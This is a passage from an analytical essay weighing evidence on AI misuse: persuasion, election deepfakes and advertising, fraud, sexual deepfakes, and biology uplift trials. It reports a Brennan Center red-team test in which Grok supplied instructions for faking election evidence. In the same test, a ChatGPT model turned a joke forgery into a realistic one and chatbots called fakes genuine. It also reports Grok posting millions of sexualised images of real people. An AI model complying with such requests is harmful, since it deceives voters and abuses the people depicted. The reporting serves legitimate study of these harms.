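Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. Linch describes a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which AI conversations lowered such beliefs by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a somewhat larger effect than an open conversation about basic income had in their own study. Simon mentions similar studies in which chatbots eased people's concerns about the HPV vaccine.

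These were also experiments, so they leave the same doubt about ordinary use. Outside an experiment, someone who believes that the moon landings were faked has to be willing to discuss it with a chatbot. But people who want to correct false beliefs have an advantage over covert propagandists because they can be open about their purpose. A health service, for example, can offer a chatbot that answers doubts about vaccines with long, open arguments, which worked best in the experiments.

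However, persuasive ability does not by itself favour the truth. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues cite some research in which AI led people to adopt conspiracy theories and some in which it led people to give them up. Their own participants were poor judges of accuracy, and those who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think the other side had made things up. The accuracy of a persuasive chatbot therefore depends mainly on the people who train and instruct it.

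## Elections and influence operations from 2024 to 2026

The persuasion experiments tested chatbots on people who had agreed to talk to one, whereas in elections, campaigns, pranksters and foreign governments use AI on voters who never agreed to take part. Elections are also a fairly direct test of premise 3, the claim that AI has so far added little to misinformation, because many people published forecasts before the votes.

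### What people expected in 2024

Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024, the first round of national votes after ChatGPT's release. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, collected some of the warnings about AI, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and another that anybody who wasn't worried wasn't paying attention. In a large survey of AI researchers, 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. According to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, experts feared that deepfakes would mislead voters or keep them from voting, and sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections.

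Simon and Altay had made the opposite forecast. In 2023, they and a third author published an article calling fears about AI and misinformation overblown, so in 2025 they were partly assessing their own prediction.

Shortly before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received automated calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to "save" their vote for the general election. According to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), this was the first known use of voice cloning on a significant scale to deter Americans from voting. The fake audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. A political operative later admitted to commissioning it.

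Few of the predictions came true. By October 2024, the Atlantic Council (2024), an American think tank, judged that few deepfakes had had the impact observers feared and that people treated most of them more like memes than evidence. VICE reported that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found almost no sign that AI had affected that year's European elections. After the American vote, Tech Brew's *What happened to the ‘AI election’?* (2024) also found little clear-cut evidence of an impact there, though some experts cautioned that the full story was not yet known.

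Simon and Altay also concluded that other influences had overshadowed AI, including politicians' willingness to lie and break norms. Much of their explanation predates AI. People often acquire a party loyalty early in life and interpret later messages through it, so advertising does little to change their views. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections, and nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and detected no change in turnout, polarisation or feelings about the candidates.

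These results imply that AI can do little to make things worse. If a conventional advertisement persuades almost nobody, a cheaper version made with AI will probably persuade almost nobody too. But the estimate of zero covers general elections, in which most people choose by party label. It is less reliable for primaries, such as the one in New Hampshire, or for referendums on unfamiliar questions. Simon and Altay also limited their argument to broadly democratic countries.

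### The 78 deepfakes

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections, drawn from a database kept by the magazine WIRED. For each case, they considered what the makers had used AI for and what similar content would have cost without it. About half the cases involved no intent to deceive. Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to reproduce without AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that political misinformation is not mainly an AI problem.

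Some campaigns used AI openly. In Indonesia, the party Golkar released an AI-generated video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, introduced himself and endorsed its candidates (NPR, 2024). Presumably few viewers thought he was alive. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, won the presidency soon afterwards, but that alone doesn't show that the video helped him.

WIRED's database contained only content that somebody had recognised as AI-generated. A reader who also contributed to WIRED objected that Kapoor and Narayanan had drawn a sweeping conclusion from a tiny sample of known cases, when people make AI content every day that nobody identifies. The reader also complained that the review ignored AI images that showed disaster relief failing, which some Republican politicians had begged their constituents to stop sharing.

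The objection is valid, but the missing cases could distort the picture in either direction. The most convincing fakes are the least likely to enter a database, and leaving them out would make AI look less dangerous than it is. Fakes that hardly anyone sees also escape notice, and leaving those out makes the typical fake look more influential than it is. A fake that reached millions of people would probably not stay hidden for long, because journalists and the politician it showed would notice it, but one that circulated in private messages might. The sample is therefore better evidence of how AI was used in the cases that became public than of how much AI content there was. It also cannot show how common AI fakes were compared with crude edits and mislabelled photographs, because every case in it involved AI.

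### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Some who accepted that AI had done little harm in the 2024 elections doubted that this would last. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, agreed that the effects had been far smaller than people feared, but worried that better tools could cause the feared harm in 2026.

The use of AI in political advertising grew. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, published its first count of AI advertisements for the 2026 elections in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). It updated the count in September in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood reported the October figures in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

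| Count | Advertisements | Spending | From Republican or allied sponsors | Without a disclosure of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| To 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 73% |

For the 2024 elections, the project had identified less than $50,000 of such spending. After the 2026 vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported a still higher figure for that year. Citing the journalism institute Poynter, Deck put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, and attributed 90% of the advertisements to Republican-affiliated groups. Deck does not explain how the total was calculated, but it fits the trend in the earlier counts.

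Part of the increase comes from better searching. In May, the project relied mainly on news reports, on-screen disclaimers and obvious deepfakes, and its staff had only just begun checking advertisements themselves. By September, they were also flagging suspicious visuals. This change may explain some of the fall in disclosure too, because checking visuals turns up advertisements that a search for disclaimers would miss. Campaigns may also have become more secretive, but the figures don't show how much each factor contributed. All the totals are minimums, since a convincing AI background can pass for real footage.

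The dollar figures are a poor measure of misinformation because they count what sponsors paid to show the advertisements, not how much deception there was. They also put very different uses of AI under the same label. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes uses as minor as replacing stock footage of a handshake. At the other extreme, an advertisement for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented speech about God and gender.

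Federal rules don't require political ads to label their use of AI, and according to Greenwood only 30 states require some form of disclaimer. But in a survey of likely voters by the foundation of the political consultants' trade association, 95% called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said.

Paid advertising weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, because a Senate campaign can buy an audience, while a stranger who posts a deepfake has to hope that people share it. Buying an audience does not ensure that viewers believe the advertisement, however. The Express Tribune (2026) reported before the November vote that strategists and experts thought the AI advertisements seemed effective, and cited a study in which people struggled to identify deepfake videos and changed their opinions after watching them. Changes of opinion in a study do not necessarily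 translate into votes. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, reported contrary evidence that consumers tended to prefer advertisements made by people, but those preferences do not necessarily translate into votes either.

The AI advertisements probably changed few votes, because ordinary political advertising has little effect. But that inference is based on earlier campaigns, and the 2026 spending counts do not confirm it. The overall election result cannot confirm it either. Republicans bought most of the advertisements, and in May Democrats already looked well placed to take the House of Representatives. If Republicans lose, they might have lost by more without the advertisements.

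### Asking a chatbot about the election

Voters can also encounter false claims in chatbots' answers. In August 2026, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, published tests of whether six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, make such claims. Lawrence Norden, a co-author, described the tests to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, such as rigged voting machines or fake ballots dumped after the polls closed. They pressed the chatbots repeatedly because models often end up agreeing with a persistent user.

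Every chatbot disputed every theory, which was a better result than Norden had expected. The replies often praised the user's patriotism or sympathised with their suspicions before giving the evidence, and Norden thinks this makes a correction more persuasive.

The details were less reliable. A third of the responses contained a factual error, and half contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. The test used familiar theories that fact-checkers had already debunked at length. A chatbot would have more trouble correcting a false story about an event from the same morning, although Norden expects most new stories to repeat the old themes.

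The Brennan Center then tried to use AI to make false evidence for the same theories. All the chatbots gave advice on making content convincing. When the researchers asked for a hundred ready-made instructions for generating fakes, most refused, but Grok complied, writing that some of the material could lead to civil unrest and that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity. Every image tool the researchers then tried produced at least a fair number of deceptive pictures. One ChatGPT model refused to forge a document from the Department of Homeland Security but offered a joke version with a warning label, from a "Department of Hypothetical Security". A faster ChatGPT model then removed the label and put in the department's real name.

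The chatbots also often called such AI images genuine, including ones they had made themselves, and sometimes invented events that the images supposedly showed. A California law that took effect in August requires companies to put hidden marks in the images their systems generate, but it does not require one company's detector to read another's marks.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, which found that chatbots generally answered questions about eligibility and when, where and how to vote accurately 92% to 95% of the time. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge*, by Democracy Works, reports that in tests before Scotland's May 2026 election, chatbots answered 34% of questions incorrectly and mixed up some of the candidates.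 The two tests used different questions, so the gap doesn't show how much more reliable chatbots are on American elections.

Only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each had asked one question about how to vote and 5% to 8% of the answers had been wrong, 0.4% to 0.6% of adults, or more than a million people, would have received a wrong answer. Many of the errors would have been harmless, and some of these people would have checked with an official source, but a wrong deadline can prevent someone from voting even if nobody intended it.

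### Russian and Iranian operations

Foreign governments ran covert campaigns long before they had language models. In September 2024, the US Department of Justice disrupted Doppelganger, a Russian operation that ran a network of websites and promoted some of them with ads made using generative AI. The Atlantic Council thought other operations almost certainly remained undiscovered.

OpenAI has reported closing ChatGPT accounts tied to Russian and Iranian operations. In an Iranian operation it described in 2024, the operators used ChatGPT to write articles for websites that posed as news outlets. Governments planted false stories in the press for generations without AI, so ChatGPT probably made a familiar kind of campaign easier rather than making a new kind possible. The account closures are also not evidence of how many people read the articles or whether any readers believed them.

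OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service. An operation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would have no ChatGPT account for OpenAI to close.

Propaganda might also reach voters through chatbots, and the pro-Russian "Pravda" websites appear to be an attempt to make this happen. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, in which popular chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign states. The AI summaries above search results did less well but still rejected the stories most of the time. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, reported in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that no model it tested affirmed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time. Some were evasive, however, and Meta's Muse Spark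 gave ambiguous or hedged responses to 22% of such claims. If the websites were meant to make chatbots repeat propaganda in English, these results suggest that they have mostly failed so far.

### Why a small effect is hard to prove

Researchers can usually show that a particular deepfake existed, and they can often estimate how many people saw it. To find out whether it changed votes, they need to know how the same people would have voted without it, which they cannot observe because each election happens only once. Comparing a district that had many AI advertisements with one that had none would mostly show which races were close, because campaigns advertise where they expect it to matter.

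An experiment solves this by deciding at random who sees an advertisement, but it needs a great many people to detect a small effect. Where voters split about evenly between two candidates, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 3.9 / d²,

where d is the difference in vote share between the groups, written as a fraction. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size by the usual statistical standard. A one-point difference (d = 0.01) requires about 39,000 people in each group.

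An effect can be large enough to decide a close race but too small for almost any study to detect. Suppose a million people vote and the winner leads by 5,000 votes. If 2,501 of the winner's supporters had switched sides, a shift of a quarter of a percentage point, the other candidate would have won. Detecting that shift would take more than 600,000 people in each group of a study. Very large studies do exist, such as one cited by Simon and Altay of an eight-month online advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters. It was big enough to show that the advertisements had changed turnout slightly.

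The effect is easier to detect if it is concentrated. If only a tenth of voters saw the fake and it caused the whole shift, it would have moved that tenth by 2.5 points, and a study would need only about 6,300 people in each group. But researchers would have to know about the fake beforehand, which is unlikely because its makers probably wouldn't tell them.

To measure the harm that AI adds, researchers would need to compare voters who saw the Paxton campaign's AI advertisement with voters who saw whatever the campaign would have shown instead. Without AI, the campaign could still have attacked Talarico with an actor, a cartoon or a misleading quotation, so the difference between the two groups is probably smaller than the effect of the advertisement as a whole.

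The sceptics have good evidence against the forecast of an "Armageddon", because a swing of five or ten points caused by deepfakes would have been hard to miss in polls and results. They have much weaker evidence that AI has never tipped a close race, since an effect small enough to be hard to detect could do that. People who suspect that it has cannot show that it happened in any particular race, and the difficulty of detecting an effect is no reason to assume there was one.

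Votes may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (Axios, 2026), the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily worries less about AI fakes duping people than about the liar's dividend, which lets dishonest people dismiss real evidence as fake. For example, if a voter sees ten damaging videos of politicians, cannot tell which two are fake, and believes none of them, the voter avoids two false stories but rejects eight true ones. A fact-checker who counted only how many fakes the voter believed would record this as an improvement.

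Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, described to Rogelberg the same temptation to decide "I'm not going to believe anything". The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that even voters who know a video is synthetic may come away with worse feelings about the politician in it. If so, a label would not remove all of the video's influence.

There is less evidence for these harms than for the spending on advertisements. In a March 2026 Marist University poll, reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans expected AI content to spread misinformation about the midterms. The poll shows worry, and perhaps how readily people would accept a politician's claim that a real recording was fake. Researchers could test this by showing people a genuine recording and varying whether the politician calls it a deepfake. The experiment would still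 miss anyone who has stopped paying attention to political videos.

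## Fraud and sexual deepfakes

A fraudster with a cloned voice only has to convince one person for long enough to get a payment, while a false story about a politician has to convince thousands of voters before it can change an election. A teenager's fake nude picture of a classmate can humiliate her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

The cost of making each fake limits voice-cloning fraud, and AI has cut that cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI lets someone make a convincing fake for $1. A political video that changes one viewer's vote in a thousand would still need a million viewers to move a thousand votes. But if a scammer phones parents in their daughter's voice and one parent in a thousand sends $10,000, the scammer takes in $10 on average for every dollar spent, and nobody else has to hear the recording. Premise 3 covers only "much misuse", and these crimes are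 among the likeliest exceptions.

### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from people who have lost money to online crime. Its 2025 report, published in April 2026, was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. Total losses reached $20.877 billion, according to PPC Land, 26% more than the year before. The report counted 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, about 2% of the total, and these accounted for $893 million, or about 4% of the losses.

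The AI figure depends on what victims write in their complaints, so it can be too low or too high. Someone who spent months confiding in a chatbot that posed as a suitor may never learn that it was a chatbot. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks its AI count could be too low. But victims may also blame AI for a voice that a human actor imitated, or mention AI only because an investment swindler advertised an AI trading program that didn't exist.

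Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-linked losses, only about 7% of the $8.6 billion that people lost to all investment scams. Because these scams tend to involve large losses with or without AI, they help explain why the average AI-linked complaint involved about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

Recorded AI losses cannot explain most of the growth in fraud. Total fraud losses rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. AI-linked losses would account for only a fifth of that increase even if criminals had never used AI in 2024 and none of the AI-linked losses in 2025 would have happened otherwise. Without those losses, the total would still have risen by about 21%. Complaints also rose by 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

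The marginal harm is harder to estimate because it depends on how much was lost to frauds in which criminals used AI, and what share of those losses they could not have caused without it. If the losses were $893 million and the share was one half, AI added about $450 million, or 2% of all reported losses. If victims failed to notice AI in four out of five cases, the same calculation gives about $2.2 billion, or 11%. Neither number is known well enough to choose between these results, but in both, most online fraud losses would have occurred without AI.

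### A video call in Hong Kong

Averages don't show how much difference AI can make to a single fraud. In February 2024, Hong Kong police described a case in which a company's finance employee received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but the fraudsters then arranged a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, which police believed had been made from existing videos. The call convinced the employee, who made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Arup, a British engineering firm, confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim.

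Long before deepfakes, criminals posed as a boss or a supplier by email to redirect payments. Victims reported losing $3 billion this way in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. But in Arup's case, the employee was suspicious of the written message until the video overcame those doubts. The marginal harm may therefore have been close to the full $25 million, although determined fraudsters might have found another way to persuade the employee.

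Arup's employee could have stopped the fraud without detecting the deepfake, by ringing the chief financial officer on a known number before paying. A company can make such a call compulsory above a certain sum, but families rarely have rules like that. The elderly couple deceived by a clone of their son's voice could also have rung him, but they thought he needed the money urgently. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists bogus videos of loved ones, cloned voices and fake identity documents among the methods that the FBI now describes.

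### How many people sexual deepfakes affect

"Nudification" apps take a single photograph of a clothed person, such as one from social media, and generate a realistic fake nude in seconds. Euronews (2026) puts worldwide downloads of deepfake pornography apps at more than 705 million. This figure is a poor guide to the number of victims, since a user may download five apps out of curiosity or use a single app on every girl in a class.

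Surveys of possible victims are more informative. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports an 11-country study conducted with the child protection network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL. In each country, interviewers questioned about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 and about 1,000 parents or carers. UNICEF estimated from the answers that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the previous year. In some countries, the rate was one child in 25.

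The figure of 1.2 million comes from applying the national rates to all children online in those countries. A rate of one in 25 means that about 40 children in a sample of 1,000 said it had happened to them, so chance could move that rate by about a percentage point either way. The children could also report only the pictures they knew about. But even half the estimate would be 600,000 victims, and the survey did not depend on reports to the police.

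The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, counts images instead of victims. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives the IWF's total for 2025 as 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos, up 14%. AI videos rose from 13 to 3,440, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Together, these figures imply that still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Still images then rose again, and the IWF assessed 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026 alone, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026).

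AI still accounts for a small part of the abuse material that the IWF deals with. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports in 2025, about 20,000 more than in 2024, while the number of AI-generated images and videos grew by only about 1,000, so most of the growth must have had other causes. These figures show no sign that synthetic images are replacing pictures of real abuse. UNICEF argues that synthetic images increase demand for abusive material and make it harder for police to identify children who need help.

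Reports from children themselves are rising too. The IWF's Report Remove service lets people under 18 in Britain report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, 420 reports involved pictures the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. According to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, some of the pictures may have come from ordinary editing software. Growing awareness of the service could also explain part of the increase.

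### Grok's image editing

The clearest evidence of what AI can add to sexual deepfake abuse comes from a sudden surge of requests on the social media platform X. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account there. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Many users then asked for similar pictures of women and children, often with less clothing or in sexual positions.

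Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked some by eye. They cautiously estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that there were just over three million sexualised images of men, women and children.

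Both estimates are of "sexualised" images, and the Center's definition included people in underwear or swimwear. Some later accounts overstated this evidence. Eunews, for example, described the Center's three million images as "sexually explicit". The Center's figure of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children was extrapolated from 101 in its sample, and some may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. The totals don't show how many people appeared in the images or how many had consented.

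The increase is too large for these doubts to explain. Even if every image Grok posted in the earlier nine days had been sexualised, the cautious estimate for the next nine would still be almost six times as high. Some users might otherwise have used a nudification app, but those apps did not publish the results under the victim's own post. Conger and colleagues compare the episode with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The totals aren't equivalent, because making a video takes more work than typing a request to Grok, but the forum's collection took years to build.

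In the marginal risk formula, AI mainly raises the number of attempts to make sexual deepfakes. Nearly every attempt succeeds, because a sexual image, unlike a scam, doesn't have to get past a spam filter or a bank clerk to harm the person it shows. Ten times as many attempts therefore cause about ten times the harm.

On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users, and the number of pictures soon fell sharply. About a week later it stopped Grok's public account from showing real people in revealing clothes, though the separate app and website still made sexual images in private. Building refusals into a product can evidently prevent a great deal of harm when the company runs the product itself, but it has no effect on open-weight models running on a user's own computer.

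### What the EU ban covers

The European Parliament announced in mid-January 2026, during the Grok controversy, that it would seek a ban on nudification apps. The ban became part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and has applied since 2 December 2026. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, it covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

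A company breaks the law if it offers an AI system intended to make such content, or if the content is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of a general system that lacks reasonable safeguards against it. The second condition matters most for chatbots, because their makers can say they intended other uses. Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden content. The adult part of the ban does not cover edits that expose no more of a person's intimate parts than the original did and leave the sexual activity it shows unchanged. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

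The ban may not cover many of the pictures that provoked it, because its text refers to intimate parts and explicit activity, and a picture that puts a stranger in a bikini may show neither. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) points out that the ban also does not remove material already online. A national regulator told Tech Policy Press in June that practical enforcement arrangements were "not yet fully defined at the EU level".

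### Known crimes and new victims

Sceptics can reply that fraud and sexual abuse are old crimes with known remedies. Banks can delay suspicious payments, police can arrest the person who made an image, and platforms can take it down. On this view, governments should enforce the law better rather than treat AI as a new kind of danger. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, similarly doubts that adding new rules in Europe is better than enforcing the old ones. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks its services create, yet none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. The European Commission was still investigating in December.

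Legal remedies were incomplete, since many countries punished people for sharing sexual deepfakes but not for making them. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a survey of such laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly, notes that England and Wales made creating an intimate image without consent an offence only in 2025. South Korea goes further, with up to seven years in prison for making a sexual deepfake and up to three for possessing or watching one. In October 2026, the Home Office published guidance for British police on new offences aimed at people who make or supply the tools for creating such images.

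Even a complete law deals with one offender at a time. When making a fake took skill and hours of work, a woman who was not famous had little reason to expect one of herself. Conger and colleagues found that some of the women in Grok's pictures appeared to be everyday users of X. The offence hasn't changed, but more people are now possible victims, and police, schools and hotlines have to handle all the resulting cases.

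This answer is strong for sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of such images considerable in 2024, before Grok produced a surge of them. But the sceptics are right that ordinary measures can help, since X reduced the number of these images within days once it decided to act.

The answer has less support so far for fraud. AI has helped criminals take large sums from particular victims, but nobody has shown that it has greatly increased the number of people defrauded. The FBI's count of AI-linked complaints has no earlier year for comparison. If the bureau counts complaints the same way for 2026, the results will be the first official measure of how fast AI-linked fraud is growing in the United States.

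## Cyberattacks and biological weapons

A cloned voice or a fake nude usually harms one person or family at a time, while a biological weapon could kill thousands of people and a cyberattack could close hospitals across a region. Even a slightly higher chance of either attack could matter more than all the AI-linked fraud the FBI has counted. Most people who might want to carry out such attacks lack the skill, so AI would greatly increase the danger if it supplied that skill.

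The evidence for the two dangers differs because of where the work takes place. People have to make a biological weapon in a laboratory, where an AI system mostly gives advice. A cyberattack takes place on computers, so an AI agent can carry it out itself.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial measures how much AI help changes what people can do. Researchers recruit people with similar experience, divide them at random into two groups and give both groups the same tasks. One group can use AI. The other can use only what it would have without AI, usually the internet, and its results are the baseline for measuring marginal risk. If 10% of the internet group succeed and 20% of the AI group do, AI has doubled the success rate. The groups are divided at random because people who choose to use AI may already be keener or more skilled.

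Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose harmless tasks that need similar skills. In early 2024, the research institute RAND and OpenAI each published a trial in which people worked on written plans and questions about biological threats. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI, meaning one too large to attribute to chance. Both trials tested models of GPT-4's generation, which are now outdated, and neither included laboratory work.

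Tests of knowledge have since given much more alarming results. One covers how to solve problems that come up in virology laboratories. Anthropic reported that Claude's score on this test rose within a year from below that of world-class experts to comfortably above it, even though the experts answered questions only in their own specialities.

AI can also pass some of this knowledge on to beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave biology questions and coding tasks, all done on a computer, to novices who had AI and novices who had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with AI. On several tests, novices with AI came close to human experts or beat them. The only test where AI made no clear difference was one with long written answers on virology.

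Like a driving theory test, these tests measure knowledge but not practical skill. They also give the model precise questions written by experts, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, judge whether the advice is right and then carry it out by hand.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices' laboratory ability directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models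 ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

All participants received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to groups. They were given goals but no methods, so they had to work out how to do each task and choose materials from a stock list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

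The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either. The difference came closest to significance for growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

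The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people finished. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

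After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers decided to combine the results from all five of the trial's tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results probably reflect a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm.

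A modest benefit at each step could still matter over a long project. If a novice has a 20% chance of completing each of five difficult steps, the chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. If AI raises the chance at each step by a factor of 1.4, to 28%, the chance of completing all five becomes 0.28⁵, or about 1 in 580, which is more than five times as high but still small. The gains may not multiply as they do in this example. For the three core tasks together, the estimated gain in the combined analysis was only a factor of 1.3.

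The participants' records help explain why models with strong test scores gave beginners so little help. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners didn't know enough to notice. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. Those who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

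The trial left out several obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. But it used models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old, and people have had more practice with AI since then. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

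AI companies have to decide how to release each new model without waiting for an eight-week trial. Anthropic compares its models with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, defined in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

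On 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not the higher CB-2 threshold. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reached the same verdict on the new model because it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic had already called its CB-2 decision "much less clear" for Mythos 5, released in June, than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

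In the laboratory trial, beginners with AI did no better at the core tasks. Anthropic's CB-1 verdict may differ because it covers models more than a year newer and people with a basic technical background, which most of the trial's participants lacked. The threshold also triggers safeguards. Applying them too early blocks some harmless questions, but a company that waits for proof may act too late.

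In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. According to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expert teams used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still cited only loosely relevant research and overestimated how new its ideas were.

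Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this method would catch a sudden change in advance. Each model scores a little higher than the last, Anthropic decides whether the total is high enough, and outsiders do not know what score would have changed its decision. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures. The November results suggest that better software could be one way, since some of the teams' difficulties came from the software around the model. Better research tools might therefore raise performance sharply without any new model for Anthropic to test.

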